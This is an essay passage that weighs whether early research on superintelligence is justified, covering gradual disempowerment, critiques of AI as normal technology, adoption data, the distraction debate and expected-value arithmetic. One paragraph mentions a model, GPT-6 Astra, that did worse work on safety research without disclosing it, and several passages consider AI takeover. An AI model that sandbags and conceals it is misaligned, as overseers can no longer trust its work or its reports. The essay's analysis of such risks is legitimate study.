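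Competition could drive this even if most people disliked the result. A company that keeps human managers might lose customers to one that uses faster, cheaper AI instead, and a government that relies on human analysts might fall behind a rival that doesn't. At present, even an undemocratic government has some reason to keep people content, because it needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in its army. If AI did nearly all the work, a general strike would have little effect, and if the army consisted of machines, there would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

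Alignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because each AI system could be doing what its user asked. An aligned superintelligence might explain the problem, but by then people who wanted to act on its advice might have too little power to do so. That makes the problem a strong candidate for early attention.

It might not go that far. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments compete for their support because they vote. Votes and property rights might protect everyone else in the same way. But these protections currently depend on judges, officials and police who have human interests of their own, and nobody knows how well the protections would survive if AI did those jobs.

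It's also hard to know when to respond to a gradual change, since each step may seem too small to justify a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a definite sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI automating half of the labour of machine learning researchers. People could set similar thresholds for human influence, such as a certain share of a government's decisions that no official has examined.

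### Preparations that expire

Some preparations for the early period may stop being useful almost as soon as they are ready. Some animal advocates, for example, are planning AI training for charity staff, AI tools for finding grants, and studies of how AI might affect farming. Another advocate replied in 2026 that the only plausible futures are ones where AI progress slows down or where superintelligence changes the world so radically that factory farming ends. On this view, there won't be a lasting period in which AI is immensely powerful but today's farms, laws and lobby groups carry on as before.

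If that is right, training charity staff to use AI is valuable only until AI becomes easy enough to use without training, or does the charity's work itself. The advocate, whose main concern isn't AI, would rather fund direct research on whether an aligned superintelligence would care about animals, and whether that depends on how people align it.

The objection is stronger the longer the transition lasts. Suppose a training programme costs as much as ten months of its benefits. If AI makes it obsolete after eight months, the programme loses money. If it stays useful for three years, its benefits are worth 3.6 times its cost. The advocate needs the transition to be short, and accepts that ordinary campaigning has more merit if AGI is far away.

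Even a short-lived preparation can have a lasting effect. A course that teaches diplomats to use AI might be obsolete within a year, but if it helps them negotiate a better treaty, that treaty could last for decades. A grant-finding tool is less likely to have a lasting effect, unless the money it finds goes to something that lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that for many preparations, little is lost if they turn out to be unnecessary, and compare them to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. This argument is more persuasive for preparations that mostly cost money than for those that take up a year of a scarce researcher's time.

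### Will others do the work anyway?

Many early-period problems affect businesses and voters quickly, so they attract attention without any help from people who worry about superintelligence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter in August saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Google had set itself a 2029 deadline for replacing its encryption, according to Otto. One more researcher may add little to an effort of that size. If 20,000 people work on one problem and 200 on another that is equally important, the logarithmic model used earlier makes an extra person 100 times as valuable on the smaller one. (Both numbers are invented.)

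But attention doesn't always go where it's needed. Most of the world's websites depended on PHP's small team while companies spent heavily on security elsewhere. People can also pay attention to a risk and still misunderstand it. After the December warnings, experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though businesses should still move quickly to new methods (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

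People also tend to focus on a problem once its harm is visible, which may be too late for agreements that depend on nobody knowing who will win. No company loses money this year because the US and China haven't agreed to share the benefits of superintelligence. Researchers who want to help with the early period could look for problems like this, where the opportunity to act will disappear before the harm appears.

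### Reaching superintelligence with no groundwork

Neglecting superintelligence itself is also risky. Suppose people handle the early period well, with secure software, capable governments and a treaty that forbids companies to train a system far beyond human ability until they can show it is safe. A company then says it can show this. If nobody has worked out what evidence would be enough, officials have to choose between blocking the company indefinitely and accepting evidence they can't judge. They could ask AI for help, but they would need a way to judge that help too. If they chose wrongly and the system took over, people could lose everything they had gained in the early period.

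Good work on the years before superintelligence would reduce this danger, since capable governments would be more likely to wait and better able to use AI's advice. But the missing research would still have to be done, and if developers refused to wait, there might be no time for it.

The history of post-quantum cryptography supports starting early on distant threats. In 2015 nobody had a quantum computer able to break widely used encryption, and nobody is known to have one now. If cryptographers had worked only on nearer dangers, the NSA would have had no approved replacements to recommend in December 2026. However, cryptographers had a great advantage over people who study superintelligence. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor had published a method by which a quantum computer could factor large numbers, so they knew in mathematical detail how one kind of attack would work and could test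 their designs against it on paper. Superintelligence researchers have no comparable description of what they are preparing for, and a large part of their work is trying to produce one.

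## Is it reasonable if superintelligence is distant or may never come?

Some critics think it is too early to describe superintelligence usefully. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They wrote that when the Industrial Revolution began, people could have gained something by imagining an industrialised society and getting ready for it, but had no hope of foreseeing electricity or computers.

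Narayanan and Kapoor counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word didn't mean unimportant. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and other people adopt those products and fit their work around them. Each stage can only go so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to transform the economy. They also called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Because they rejected scenarios of very fast takeoff, they saw no need to look further ahead.

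### Fast progress, slow change

Proponents of this view now concede much more about AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI.

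Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials and ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. They want institutions to change, unlike people who mainly want to protect existing jobs and rules from AI.

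Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience is a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, organisations are more resilient if they can quickly replace a broken encryption method. Kapoor and colleagues see alignment as only one defence among several, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, including to people who would still intend harm even if their models were well aligned.

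The change since 2025 makes the position easier to defend, but also conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI improving itself. He isn't very worried about that possibility. He and his colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and point to the AI-written research papers that expert reviewers rejected in the test Kapoor helped to run. They plan to repeat such tests regularly, so even these sceptics want some early research on whether superintelligence is coming.

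The weak point in their argument is that bottlenecks are much tighter in some places than in others. An AI company can let its own model write code without the kind of regulatory approval a hospital needs before using a new drug. Narayanan himself remarks that AI researchers and software engineers have had to adapt before lawyers and journalists. An intelligence explosion would therefore begin in an industry that adopts AI unusually quickly. Slow change in hospitals wouldn't hold it back, though slow experiments and scarce chips still could.

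Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the premise more completely. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they call it a category error to treat large models as early forms of self-motivated agents. They compare the models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise how people relate to one another. A language model, for example, connects its user with the many people who wrote its training text. If they are right, people preparing for a superintelligent agent with its own aims are preparing for something from 1990s science fiction.

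Farrell and Shalizi's comparison is less reassuring than it may sound, because financial markets have ruined people who had no way to stop them, even though nobody thinks markets have desires. Developers also now build agents out of language models and train them to pursue goals over many hours. When GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it, the practical problem was the same whether or not the model had motives. Farrell and Shalizi give good reasons to distrust stories about an all-powerful machine mind, but an AI system could be very capable and hard to control without resembling one.

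### What do the adoption figures show?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any part of the business, which immediately raised the figure. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the October data, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

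In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of these businesses told the Census Bureau that AI hadn't changed how many people they employed over the previous six months. The rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, a much higher share than the Census Bureau found with different questions and different firms. But the executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

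All of this supports the claim that AI spreads slowly, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence because AI's capabilities have advanced faster than its adoption. In roughly the year that AI proved several famous conjectures, the share of American businesses using it rose by about seven percentage points. Survey results would look similar throughout a silent intelligence explosion.

Adoption could still affect when superintelligence is built, because it affects funding. AI companies pay for larger training runs partly with revenue from customers and partly with investment that depends on expected future customers. If most businesses continued to see no benefit, investors might stop funding these runs, which could delay superintelligence by decades. A sceptic who relies on the adoption figures needs an argument like this to connect them to superintelligence.

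### Presentists and futurists

Many opponents of superintelligence research object more to the effect of talking about superintelligence than to the forecast itself. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote that worries about superintelligence were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She meant the sexism and racism that developers were building into software used in workplaces and courts. Baum (2016) quoted her in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where he argued that people didn't have to choose between the two concerns.

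Baum (2018) developed the argument two years later in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He calls people "presentists" if they want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists" if they want it to go to AI that could radically transform the world. Presentism grew out of early researchers' failed predictions of human-level AI, after which most of the field turned to narrow systems that worked. Some researchers avoided more ambitious subjects because they were afraid of losing respectability.

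Many futurists start instead from the ethical view that all lives, including future ones, count equally. They also believe that the future could contain far more people than the present. Baum points out the irony that belief in equality leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing software and others to neglect that bias in favour of problems that might affect many more people later.

Baum wanted both groups to unite against researchers who build AI purely for its intellectual interest and leave the consequences to others. He proposed three kinds of work that would serve both groups. The first was to make concern for society normal among AI researchers. The second was technical research that applies to weak and strong systems alike, such as how to keep a machine from causing harmful side effects as it pursues its goal. An armed drone might kill civilians on its way to a target, and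 a superintelligence that trades shares might attack people to improve its returns. The third was policy work, since a government that hires AI experts to regulate self-driving cars will still have them when stronger systems arrive.

Baum's shared agenda leaves out most direct superintelligence research. For example, proving that a training method is safe at any level of ability does little to help fix a biased program that rates defendants as dangerous, or vice versa. Baum's technical proposal also assumes that lessons from today's systems carry over to much stronger ones, which Irving and others doubt. A funder who has paid for everything that helps both groups must still divide the remaining money between them.

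### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

The charge came back after ChatGPT appeared. *Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of AI doomsday changes what people worry about.

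They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, participants rated how likely such outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. In the third, participants gave all three ratings.

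The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, every group considered immediate harms likelier than existential ones.

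The one exception was in the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke.

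These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants saw a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas newspaper readers see such stories for years. Participants also rated the two dangers separately, so they could be very worried about both, but a ministry with one AI team has to decide what that team works on.

### Attention and research budgets

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, considered whether the two causes compete for media attention, funding or talent. She thought articles about superintelligence were doing so much harm that she would have been happy for them to stop. In her view, funding for both causes was growing and hardly overlapped, because donors who cared about advanced AI wouldn't otherwise have paid for work on immediate problems. She also thought the two causes attracted different people.

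Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are more concerned in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that one of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. A survey of newspaper readers would not detect this kind of influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

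The evidence on politics is mixed but doesn't favour the charge. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke it down into claims they could check, such as the claim that talk of extinction leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. They note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They found the charge largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, might do nothing about extinction. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in AI development, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

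Krakovna's two pies also suggest that direct research on superintelligence may take little money from work on discrimination and a good deal from safety work on the AI systems that come before superintelligence. If Resolution had never existed, its $108 million might well have gone to testing next year's models, because the same funders could support that work and the same kind of researcher could do it. The money would probably not have gone to lawyers challenging biased sentencing software.

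### Does a small chance justify the research?

Baum describes the standard futurist answer to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, which is that even a small chance that AI could kill everyone makes the subject worth attention, however many decades away it is. Whether this justifies research depends on the product of three quantities: the probability of the disaster, the number of people at stake, and the tractability of early work, meaning the chance that a project begun now would prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen.

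If there is a 1% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, the expected loss is 80 million lives, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. A £10 million programme on the theory of superintelligence that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the disaster would save 80,000 lives in expectation. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) says the best charities working on present problems save about 4 lives per £10,000, so they would save about 4,000 with the same money. The research would therefore save about twenty times as many lives in expectation, even though the disaster is very unlikely.

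Now suppose superintelligence is fifty years away. There might be a 10% chance that the theory fits the systems people eventually build, which is where nearsightedness comes in. There might be a 1% chance that nobody else would have worked it out by then, with fifty years and much better AI to help, and a 0.1% chance that having it makes the difference. Multiplying these gives a tractability of one in a million. The programme now saves 80 lives, and the charities save fifty times as many. (The probabilities are invented, but someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would struggle to make all three large.)

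The probability of the disaster is the same 1% in both cases. The argument fails on tractability, which falls the further away superintelligence is, because the work is more likely to miss its target and others have longer to do it better. This objection may not apply to a sceptic who expects superintelligence either soon or never. If the whole 1% falls within the next few years, others have little time to do the work, and the programme could be as tractable as a believer would estimate.

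A long wait for superintelligence helps research that can't be hurried, such as the pieces Soares describes as taking 25 years, but researchers would have to choose the right pieces now. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison suggests that they can't, since even a patient engineer in 1780 wouldn't have known to study semiconductors.

### How much depends on future generations?

The calculation changes completely if future people count. Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is at least

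$$0.001\times10^{7}\times10^{10}=10^{14}$$

or 100 trillion. They hold that a person's suffering or happiness matters equally whenever it happens. If £1 billion of grants could reduce the chance of a ruinous AI outcome by 0.001%, they calculate, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. With 100 trillion people at stake, even the programme with a one-in-a-million tractability saves a million.

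David Thorstad, a philosopher who has also made the distraction charge, questions a step that often accompanies such numbers. People tend to infer that if the risk of extinction is high, reducing it must be enormously valuable. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he shows that a high risk can make it less so. Suppose each century has value *v* and the same risk *r* of ending humanity. If people lower this century's risk by a small amount *δ*, they gain that extra chance of living through this century, of then surviving the next, and so on:

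$$\delta\,[\,v+(1-r)v+(1-r)^2v+\dots]=\frac{\delta v}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to last only 1/0.2 = 5 centuries, with about 50 billion people living in that time. The £10,000 donation then saves 5 lives instead of 10,000, which is hardly better than the 4 saved by the charities. Rescuing humanity from one danger is worth much less if another is likely to destroy it soon afterwards.

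The common answer is that the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer. This is easier to believe about AI than about asteroids, because an aligned superintelligence might protect people from later threats. The table shows what the £10 million programme would achieve on each assumption, with the chance of disaster still at 1%. The charities would save about 4,000 lives with the same money.

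| Who counts, and how safe the future is | People at stake | Lives saved if tractability is 1 in 1,000 | Lives saved if tractability is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8 billion | 80,000 | 80 |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk every century | 50 billion | 500,000 | 500 |
| Future people too, with a 0.1% risk per century after this one | 10 trillion | 100 million | 100,000 |
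| Future people too, on Greaves and colleagues' estimate | 100 trillion | 1 billion | 1 million |

The programme beats the charities in every row if early work is reasonably tractable, so supporting it doesn't require an unusual moral view. If tractability is very low, the programme beats them only for someone who both values future people as much as present people and expects the future to be long and safe.

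Some philosophers who care about the future reject the premise about numbers. They think it is good to make people's lives better but not to create more people with good lives, so they don't count the people who would never be born as a loss from extinction. Greaves and colleagues reply that AI should still matter to these philosophers, because advanced AI systems could copy themselves and last indefinitely. Their values could therefore affect whoever lives later, even if humanity was never going to die out. This reply gives stronger support to work on what aims superintelligence should have than to work that only prevents extinction.

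Loi and colleagues object that the whole method presents experts' guesses as probabilities and lets imaginary future billions outweigh the rights of people alive now. Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the choice, because a funder who ignores superintelligence is also betting on how likely it is. But the objection about false precision is strong in the last column of the table, where the programme has a one in 100 million chance of saving humanity. Nobody can tell that chance apart from zero, or rule out a similar chance that the research would do harm, for example by helping a company build superintelligence sooner. With 100 trillion people at stake, an error that small is enough to change the expected result from a million lives saved to a million lost.
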